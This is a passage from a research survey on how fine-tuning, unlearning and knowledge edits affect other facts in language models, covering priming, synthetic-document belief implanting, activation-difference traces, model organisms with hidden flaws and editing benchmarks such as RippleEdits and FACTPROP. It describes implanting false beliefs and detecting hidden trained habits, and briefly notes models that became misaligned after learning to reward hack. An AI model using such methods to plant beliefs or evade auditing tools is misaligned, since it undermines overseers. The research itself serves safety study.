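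On a scale where 0.5 means that a test can't tell two models apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly, ordinary questions scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at distinguishing hidden facts from facts never learned. Three other tests scored between 0.65 and 1.00:

- A probe tries to read the birth city from the model's representations.
- The logit lens converts the representation in a middle layer directly into word scores, as if it came from the last layer.
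- A relearning test retrains the model on half of the forgotten people and checks whether its answers about the other half improve more than they would after training on people it never knew.

These tests gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods. In the Qwen3 model, a probe recovered the cities no better than chance after unlearning with a method called RMU, but the model relearned them much faster than one that had never known them. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but failure to recover the knowledge does not prove that it is gone.

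A more powerful probe may find knowledge that a simpler one misses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders on part of the supposedly forgotten material to generate whole answers from each layer's representations, then tested them on the rest. It concluded that current unlearning methods mostly stop the model from using the knowledge but leave it in the representations.

Relearning tests have to rule out that the retraining itself supplied the answer. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about the forgotten subject that did not answer the test questions, and treated any recovery as a sign that the knowledge had only been suppressed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that a forgotten rule could become detectable again after training on data that did not contain it. This happened with two erasure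 methods that largely preserved how the network encoded its rules. With a third method, based on training a new model to imitate the old one, the rule was hard to restore even when the data included it.

Every unlearned model in Kaleem's study gave the correct city a far lower probability than a model that had never learned it, partly because of general damage. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, by contrast, the model still gave the forgotten facts a higher probability than it had before learning them. Unlearning deliberately lowers the probability of an answer, whereas spillover may only leave another answer more probable. A test for unnaturally low probabilities could therefore miss facts that spillover has hidden.

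Many of these experiments use invented facts, because researchers can then build a comparison model that never knew them. Such facts may not behave like knowledge from pretraining, so a test that works on them might fail on facts the model learned in pretraining. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe detected text that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining. On a text that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, the same probe did no better than chance at nearly every depth.

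## When new material turns up in unrelated answers

A model that gets Turin's country wrong after training on Milan usually still names a country, but training can also put new material into answers where it makes no sense. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a short, odd text about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. In one answer, polluted water was often a muddy brown but sometimes vermilion.

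Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology for when encountering one thing affects how a person responds to something related soon afterwards. In these experiments, the text about hurricanes was no longer in the model's input when it answered, so the effect had to come from the changed weights.

### One text at a time

The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 texts, which they named Outlandish. Each text contains one of twelve keywords from four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain true statements to false encyclopedia articles and fantastical stories with their words in random order.

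The researchers tested each text separately. While a model was training on other material, they replaced one of the eight examples in each training step with the text. They repeated this for 20 steps when the other material was Alpaca's instructions and usually for 40 when it was Wikipedia. Then they gave the model unfinished sentences on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured how much more probable the keyword had become.

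They defined two scores:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{text})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{text})} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \underset{\text{prompts}}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}\right]$$

The memorisation score uses the training text up to the keyword, and the priming score averages over the test prompts. The following example uses invented probabilities for "vermilion" and only two test prompts.

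| Words before the keyword | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text | 0.00002 | 0.8 | 40,000 |
| "The color of the sand typically is" | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 300 |
| "The color of polluted water is" | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 100 |

The memorisation score is 40,000 and the priming score is 200. But this model would describe sand as vermilion only three times in a thousand, so a high priming score doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Sun and colleagues therefore also let their models write freely after the prompts, and found that the keyword appeared more often. In some cases it replaced an answer the model had been very sure of, such as grey for sand.

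### Surprising words spread more

The researchers compared eight measurements that they could make before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability of the keyword in its training text. The lower that probability was, the more the keyword later appeared in unrelated answers. Above a rough threshold of one in a thousand, there was very little priming. In the invented example, the probability of "vermilion" before training is one-fiftieth of that threshold.

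Keywords that were less probable in the training text tended to produce more priming, even when their starting probabilities in the test prompts were the same. All 110 texts about vermilion, for example, share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities, and the relation still held among them, as it did for the other keywords. It therefore does not arise simply because a word that starts with a tiny probability can easily become hundreds of times more likely. Texts with improbable keywords also tend to be stranger in other ways, but priming fell when the researchers reworded texts to make the keyword less surprising, which suggests that the surprise itself matters.

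The relation held in two sizes of PaLM 2, in an instruction-trained version of it called FLAN, and in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the threshold could differ in current ones.

Priming was much weaker across themes. A text about vermilion made the word only slightly more likely after prompts about countries or jobs. The relation between surprise and priming remained even when the text appeared only once every 50 training steps, and three appearances were enough to produce it when they were 20 steps apart. An odd document that occurs three times in a developer's training data could therefore have an effect, although each step in these experiments had only eight examples, and steps with more examples would dilute the document more.

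The researchers also trained a model on two texts with different themes at once. Each text caused as much priming as it did when the model was trained on it alone. Two texts about colours might interfere with each other more, since they would push the model towards different completions of the same prompts.

Sun and colleagues don't know why surprise predicts priming. One natural explanation, based on the update rule for similar keys, is that training has to raise a surprising keyword's odds further, so more of the increase carries over to other prompts. Suppose training continues until the keyword has even odds in its text. A keyword that starts at one in 100,000 needs the logarithm of its odds to rise by 11.5, while one that starts at one in ten needs a rise of only 2.2. If a test prompt has a key overlap of 0.5 with the training text, half of each rise carries over to it. A keyword that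 was unlikely there becomes about 300 times as probable in the first case and 3 times as probable in the second.

If this were the whole explanation, priming should grow in step with memorisation during training. It did in PaLM 2 over the first five steps, but not in Llama or Gemma. The calculation also predicts a gradual rise in priming, with no threshold.

Attention may also be involved. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on new biographical facts weakened a model's attention to the key entity in a question, while training on known facts strengthened it. Wrong answers were more likely when a question's wording resembled that of the tasks with new facts. If a model relies less on "sand" and more on "the color of", vermilion becomes a possible answer to any question about colour, but not to one about jobs. This would fit the weaker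 priming across themes. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers caused little forgetting. The two findings are compatible if changes in the feed-forward layers alter the representations that the attention layers receive.

### Teaching a false fact with thousands of documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts on a much larger scale. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, including articles, papers and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. These documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 facts, including that cakes should bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F).

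The study tested belief depth, meaning how far such a fact comes to behave like one from pretraining. A model that has only memorised a sentence should repeat it when asked directly, but not use it for anything else. These models used their new facts more widely. The cake model applied the higher temperature in practical tasks, and a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models also held to most of the facts through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions.

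When the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead, the models used them but often abandoned them in debate. An editing method called AlphaEdit did poorly on most of the tests. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in to pushback more than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

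Models held new claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A belief also does not necessarily control how a model behaves after further training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, helps AI safety. The models still became misaligned more broadly once they had learned to reward hack.

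When Slocum and colleagues trained on the synthetic documents alone, the models also brought up the new subject where it didn't belong. One model was trained on documents in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. Its approval was actually controversial, and a recall followed. When asked how the US drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, the model gave Relyvrio as an example. It also mentioned the drug in advice about a career in health policy. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it wrote a scene in which a doctor reads the Relyvrio results, though the researchers had deliberately filled that request with words likely to trigger a mention.

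A fine-tuned model may bring up the new material in unrelated answers, an effect called increased salience. Adding web pages to the training data and a special tag to the start of each synthetic document made these mentions much rarer and hardly weakened the model's belief in the material. The mentions were still somewhat more common than in the original model.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

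A model can carry signs of its training subject even when it never mentions it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and ran each through a model from before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one middle-layer representation from the other and averaged the result over all the passages:

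$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here *h* is the representation, *j* the position of the token and *N* the number of passages. If training on cakes affected only text about cakes, we should learn nothing about baking from this average.

When the researchers translated the average differences into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top twenty words were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the type of training. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these words included "culinary". The researchers also added the difference to the model's representations while it answered everyday requests, which made its answers resemble the training material. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth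 stocks.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six on a game of hinting at a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had trained on. Given the average differences and five questions to each model, it identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of them. Without the differences, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

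Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' representations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at it, but it also did after similar replacements along other directions.

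The average difference resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found, except that here the training examples share a subject rather than a set of possible answers. More varied examples should therefore weaken the difference, and Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after broad training for conversation.

### A changed belief or a bias towards the subject

A model that brings up Relyvrio in career advice has not necessarily learned anything false about careers. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked them to identify it. Some named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. The models seem to have named whatever came most readily, whether or not they represented it as false. The researchers could also reduce unrelated mentions of the subject without much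 loss of belief, so salience and belief are at least partly separate effects of the same training.

The vermilion results are harder to classify. An answer that sand is vermilion is a false statement about sand, but the priming score measures only how probable one word is after certain prompts. The model that called polluted water muddy brown and sometimes vermilion had kept the ordinary answer. If fine-tuning changed what a model represents about sand, the model should also choose vermilion from a list of colours, or describe a beach that way in a story. If the model only has a bias towards the word, it should give the usual answer to a question that doesn't ask for a colour, such as whether sand looks more like straw or a tomato.

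Other evidence shows that a model can learn a behaviour without such a strong trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habits appeared where they didn't belong in an average of 0.14 per cent of answers, although the researchers had tried to keep this figure low.

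How easily the researchers could detect a habit from a model's internal activity still varied widely between training methods. They then trained new models on text written by the first ones. A tool that describes representations in words led to the right habit in 41 per cent of tests on the original models but only 16 per cent on the new ones, possibly because the new models learned from another model's ordinary answers, which lacked the unnatural style of the original training material. Style did affect Slocum and colleagues' models. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often mentioned the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than web text does.

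### What this means for experiments on narrowly trained models

Safety researchers often train a model to have a hidden flaw, then test whether their tools can find it. Such a model is called a model organism. If narrow training leaves traces in how the model processes everything it reads, the tools may succeed in these tests but miss a flaw that developed during ordinary training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data to weaken the traces, but this did not reliably make habits harder to detect in Szablewski and colleagues' tests.

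Narrow training can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. After training, the models' conversation scores were 86 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens revealed the trained habit better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't show that the damage hid the habit, but testing a tool on a damaged model could make it seem less effective than it is.

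In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out the more general problem that the loss on a narrow dataset does not constrain most of a model's behaviour. They still think narrow fine-tuning experiments can be informative when researchers understand a mechanism well enough to say whether it would operate in broader training. Some commercial training is narrow too, since companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data.

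Intrusions also occur in models with much broader training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins often in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main cause was that training for an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher rewards to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

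The rewards applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the model also mentioned the creatures more often without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This was reinforcement learning of a style rather than fine-tuning on a fact, so the mechanism may differ from the one behind vermilion sand. Reusing the model's own answers as training data probably helped the habit spread. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in its fine-tuning data.

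## Testing which other facts change after an edit

After an edit makes a model place Milan in Switzerland, the model may still give the euro as Milan's currency, or it may start placing Turin in Switzerland too. Knowledge-editing benchmarks test for both kinds of error. Researchers have run most of these benchmarks on the editing method ROME, whose formula shows where to expect unwanted changes.

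### The ROME formula

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats one weight matrix *W* in a middle feed-forward layer as an associative memory. Multiplying *W* by a subject's key vector *k* gives *Wk*, a vector that carries information about the subject. To edit a fact about Milan, the paper's editing method, ROME, requires Milan's key and a new vector for the matrix to return.

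It finds the key, *k*∗, by running the model on 50 short random openings followed by "Milan" and averaging the keys at the end of the name. It finds the new vector, *v*∗, by adjusting the layer's output at "Milan" until the model completes "Milan is in" with "Switzerland". It also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Milan is a", so that the model still describes Milan as a city.

ROME then picks the matrix that returns *v*∗ for Milan while disturbing the other stored associations as little as possible:

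$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator of Λ is the gap between what the matrix should return for Milan and what it returned before. *C* is the covariance of the keys, a table estimated from Wikipedia text that records how large the entries of typical keys are and how they vary together. Multiplying the added matrix by some other subject's key *k* gives the change in that subject's lookup:

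$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction equals 1 for Milan. Every other subject's lookup moves along the same line, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with Milan's. An ordinary training step also moves other lookups this way, but ROME weights the overlap by the inverse of *C*, which reduces the contribution of what most keys share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a key has only two entries, which are uncorrelated. The first is 3 for every city, and its average square in the Wikipedia sample is 100 times that of the second.

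| City | Key | Share of Milan's change, plain overlap | Share of Milan's change, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | (3, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Turin | (3, 0.5) | 95% | 54% |
| Osaka | (3, 0) | 90% | 8% |

The weighting protects facts about Osaka almost completely and facts about Turin only partly. It doesn't protect Milan's other facts, because the model looks them up with the same key as the edited fact. ROME protects those facts mainly by penalizing changes in the model's predictions after "Milan is a".

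### What the early tests missed

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Each record contains a fact to edit, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL got 24.2 per cent of the unrelated facts right before editing, and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after editing with any of seven methods or variants. Meng and colleagues concluded that this score is a poor measure of damage, because a fact drawn at random seldom concerns a subject close to the edited one.

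"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each statement is paired with related subjects that share the original answer. If an edit places Milan in Switzerland, the test checks that the model still rates Italy as more likely than Switzerland for other places in Italy. GPT-2 XL passed 78 per cent of these checks before editing, 75 per cent after ROME and 40 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. The same kind of fine-tuning had lowered the zsRE score by only a point. The larger GPT-J fell from 83 per cent to 79 after ROME and to 10 after fine-tuning.

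An edit about one person can change the model's answers about another. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. After edits with two methods other than ROME, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. After the ROME edit, it still called Millikan an astronomer, which is wrong but was its answer before the edit.

CounterFact has gaps too. It compares only the original and new answers, so after an edit that places Milan in Switzerland, a model that also placed Turin in Austria would pass as long as it still gave Italy a higher probability than Switzerland. All the questions about nearby subjects concern the edited relation, so they can't detect a change in Turin's population. They also don't check whether Milan's currency has changed to match its new country.

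Earlier evaluations overstated even the basic success rate of edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing methods to correct models' errors on popular question-answering datasets. Single edits worked 38.5 per cent of the time under more realistic testing, compared with the near-perfect results reported earlier. The methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row.

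*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out that the usual tests also lack negative examples. After an edit that places Milan in Switzerland, a model could pass them by answering "Switzerland" whenever it reads "Milan", even if it gives the same answer when asked which country Milan is not in. The paper added negated statements and fact-checking questions, and found that even leading methods often succeed through such shortcuts.

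### Six checks on one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, the first broad test of what should follow from an edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince also has a real sister, Tyka Nelson, and founded Paisley Park Records. The benchmark has six criteria:

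| Criterion | What to ask after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | The answer now includes Prince |
| Composition through the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The answer now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Composition through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
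| Aliases | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | The answer is still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

Logical generalisation is difficult with ROME even in this simple case. Meng and colleagues point out that it stores associations in one direction only, so it takes one edit to store that Prince's brother is Carminowe and another to store that Carminowe's brother is Prince.

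The last row of the table is open to dispute. One of the rules that Cohen and colleagues use to generate questions is that a person has the same mother as their sibling. Under that rule, the edit changes who someone's mother is, and the benchmark's designers have to decide which person's mother changes.

The facts come from the public database Wikidata. The paper lists 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, which add up to 4,000, although its abstract gives a total of 5,000. Each edit has between 19 and 27 test questions on average. The researchers counted only edits that worked, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already give correctly.

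The tests covered ROME, its multi-fact successor MEMIT, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary gradient into a more precise edit. Across models with 1.5 billion to 20 billion weights, these methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. They scored at least 87 per cent on aliases. On logical generalisation, ROME's score for GPT-J was 54 per cent with random facts but under 6 per cent with popular subjects, perhaps because more follows from an edit to a well-known subject.

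The relation specificity scores are the most surprising. After an edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 34 to 39 per cent of questions about the same subject's other relations correctly, depending on the method. On the same model, ROME passed three-quarters of CounterFact's checks on neighbouring subjects. The scoring differs, since CounterFact compares two probabilities and RippleEdits checks generated text for the right answer. But the formula also predicts a gap, because the edited fact shares its key with Milan's population but not with Turin's country.

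Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the random facts, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA averaged 83 per cent this way and 49 per cent with ROME. GPT-3, which they could test only through prompts, averaged 90 per cent. Models can evidently work out many of a fact's consequences when they read it, so the problem is what editing does to the weights. However, the fact has to stay in the prompt, and Slocum and colleagues found that models readily abandon such facts when someone disputes them.

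Even when a model answers wrongly after an edit, the edit has usually had some effect. In 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases, avoided the question with words like "unknown" in 45 per cent, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest. When the fact was in the prompt, it avoided the question in 71 per cent of failures.

### Chains of two to four facts

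MQuAKE tests longer inferences. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built questions from chains of two to four facts in which the answer to each step is the subject of the next. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters:

| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
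| Employer of that person | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Headquarters of that employer | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The model has to use both edited facts and recall without help that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. The benchmark has 9,218 such cases with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones, such as a new British prime minister. Each case comes in three wordings, and a model passes the case if it answers any of them correctly.

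On a sample of 3,000 invented cases, GPT-J edited with ROME recalled 88 per cent of the new facts. It could answer every step of the chain separately in 85 per cent of cases, but it answered only 7.4 per cent of the questions that combined the steps. Part of this difficulty is unrelated to editing, because the unedited model answered only 40.5 per cent of the original questions, even though the researchers had kept only chains whose facts it knew.

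The score probably drops further because the question never mentions the University of Glasgow. ROME's edit acts on the key that the model computes when it reads a name. Here the model has to work out which university is meant partway through its computation, possibly after the edited layer. Having the model write out its reasoning, which puts the intermediate names into the text, raised the score to 19.9 per cent.

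Zhong and colleagues also tried storing the edits in a searchable list instead of changing the weights. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split the question into steps, answer each one, and check the answer against the most relevant edit in the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly when the list held the edits for one case, but 14 per cent when it held the edits for all 3,000. The more capable GPT-3.5 scored 52 and 31 per cent. A longer list makes the right edit harder to find, but it can't damage what the model knows about other subjects.

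### Newer methods and harder questions

These models are now several years old, and the methods have improved since, but newer tests show that some old questions were too easy. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that the answers to 31.9 per cent of RippleEdits test questions appear word for word in the edit. A model can get these right by copying, so the researchers scored them separately.

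They also proposed PropMEND, which, like MEND, trains a helper network to modify the gradient from a new fact. MEND's helper learns to make the model answer rewordings of the fact, while PropMEND's learns to make it answer questions about the fact's consequences. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly. Its last two columns leave out questions whose answers appear in the edit.

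| Method | Consequences whose answer is in the edit | Other consequences | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary training on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |

Ordinary training does slightly worse than no edit when questions with copyable answers are excluded, although it seems excellent when they are included. It also loses over 40 per cent of the correct answers that should have stayed the same. PropMEND did better than the unedited model on the facts that should not have changed, which preservation alone can't explain. Its helper had trained on thousands of edits with similar questions, so the helper may have made the model better at answering such questions in general.

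Low scores on RippleEdits can also mean that a small model never knew the other facts it needed. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, Controlled RippleEdit, around well-known entities. A typical item states that an invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model then has to name the currency of Jacobson's birth country.

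PropMEND raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score on the consequences of edited facts from 8 to 64 per cent when the entities and relations had appeared in the helper's training, about the same as putting the fact in the prompt. When both the entities and the relations were new to the helper, the score was only 17.7 per cent, while putting the fact in the prompt still gave 51.9 per cent. A helper about twenty times as large, trained on over seven times as many examples, scored 98.5 per cent on familiar entities and relations but still only 17.8 per cent when both were new.

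Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared ten methods on the 839 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects, applied in batches of ten. Their own method, JNO, lists facts that should change with the edit and facts that should not, then chooses the new vectors for all the changing facts together. It allows smaller changes where a key lies close to the key of a fact it has to protect, and it refuses edits that it expects to fail. These are some of the scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

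| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions unused by a sample of the keys to be protected, and SAKE alters the model's internal activity instead of its weights. Methods have clearly improved since ROME, but even the best one misses more than a quarter of the logical consequences. The comparison may also overstate how well all ten methods work, because Huang and colleagues gave each one a set of related facts along with every edit. A developer who changes one fact may not have such a list. The scores also aren't comparable with those from 2023, because Cohen and colleagues left out failed edits and questions the model couldn't have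 answered.

### How far the damage reaches

RippleEdits tests only facts within two links of the edit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect whether editing France's capital also changed the model's answer for the population of Poland. Two newer benchmarks test more distant facts, with quite different results.

For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 584 topics from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, found up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles related to each, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions. They then measured how the drop in accuracy after unlearning changed as the articles became less similar to the target. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the closest article is about anthrax weaponisation, and the seventh closest is already about a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe.

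All eight unlearning methods did the most damage near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. Two methods, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep losses at every distance. Each method's curves were almost identical across four model families, so how far the damage spreads seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between facts by the links between them. Its benchmark, FACTPROP, is a network of 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity. The researchers kept only questions with one clear answer, so that a changed answer would nearly always be an error.

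For each test, they replaced one true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They trained a LoRA adapter on 150 questions and answers expressing the false fact, mixed with 500 about other things to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, and calculated the flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that had become wrong:

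$$\text{flip rate at distance } d = \frac{\text{correct before, wrong after}}{\text{correct before}}$$

Across about 139,000 tests, the flip rate was 21 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, 34 per cent for Qwen3.6 27B, 38 per cent for Qwen3.5 2B and 52 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B. These losses are very large for one false fact. By comparison, 8,000 new facts lowered a small model's accuracy by 15 points in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

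Zhang and colleagues report that facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones in all four models. They define a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the network that have the same answer. The type of question may explain part of the difference, since popular answers include countries such as the United States. The researchers say that the frequency of a relation may contribute.

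There is weaker evidence that updating well-connected facts also does more damage. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern most clearly in Qwen3.5 9B and less consistently in the other models. But in a separate set of 30 updates to Qwen3.5 9B, ten for each level of popularity, updates to rare facts flipped an average of 85 per cent of the tested facts, compared with 81 per cent for updates to popular facts. Rare facts have few immediate neighbours, so the figure for facts one link away is unreliable, but updates to rare facts also did more damage at three, four and five links.

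### Spread along links or general damage

A larger problem is that, in the same 30 updates, the flip rate fell by only 19 points between the nearest and the furthest facts. It was 94 per cent at one link, 80 at two, 79 at three, 76 at four and 75 at five. The paper doesn't explain why these figures are so much higher than the 52 per cent it reports for the model overall. If errors spread from fact to fact along the links, they should become much rarer with distance, but 14 of the 19 points were lost between one link and two, and the rate barely fell after that.

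In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 false facts at a time, taken from CounterFact or MQuAKE, and found that some facts sharing no entity with any of them flipped as well.

| Source of the updates | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 89.9% flipped | 76.5% flipped |
| MQuAKE | 89.7% flipped | 9.3% flipped |

Two facts that share no entity may still be connected in another way. For example, facts about the official languages of different countries may have similar keys without a short path between them, and editing one could then damage the other because their keys overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that similar names explain very few of the flips. But they compared spellings, which would miss pairs like "Milan" and "Turin", whose representations are close although they have few letters in common.

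General damage to the model is the simpler explanation for most of the flips. The researchers set aside 50 unrelated questions to test for it, saying that stable performance on them would rule out a general collapse, but they report no result. The 90 per cent flip rates on unconnected facts suggest that the Qwen model, at least, would have failed this test. Anchoring the model on popular facts that have no path to the update also lowered the flip rate at every distance, which fits general damage better than errors spreading along links between facts.

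The training method may have caused some of the forgetting. The adapter changed only the attention layers, where Kaplan and colleagues found that training causes little forgetting, so the learning rate may have been unusually high or the training unusually long. The scoring may also have exaggerated the forgetting, because an answer had to match the expected name or an accepted alternative exactly, ignoring only capitals and punctuation. A model that had started to answer in a full sentence would therefore count as having forgotten the fact.

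Researchers could separate these possibilities with a simple control that runs the same training but teaches the model the true answer, that the capital of France is Paris. Any remaining flips would come from the procedure, not the new fact. Until someone does this, FACTPROP's rates are evidence that a certain kind of fine-tuning can do severe damage, and only the extra flips near the update are evidence that damage follows links. Gemma's 9 per cent in the MQuAKE experiment shows that such severe damage isn't inevitable.

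### Too little change and too much

MQuAKE's main score counts only changes that should happen, while FACTPROP's counts only changes that should not, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other. RippleEdits covers both, but averaging its six criteria can hide which ones a model failed. A model that ignored the edit would get full marks for preservation and relation specificity and almost none for the other four, averaging about 33 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the weakest edited models in the original study.

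Huang and colleagues measured the two failures separately. For each RippleEdits edit, they calculated the share of facts that should have changed and did, and the share of facts that should have stayed the same but went from right to wrong. This time they gave the methods only the edit itself. The results for GPT-J were:

| Method | Wanted changes made | Protected facts disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
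| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
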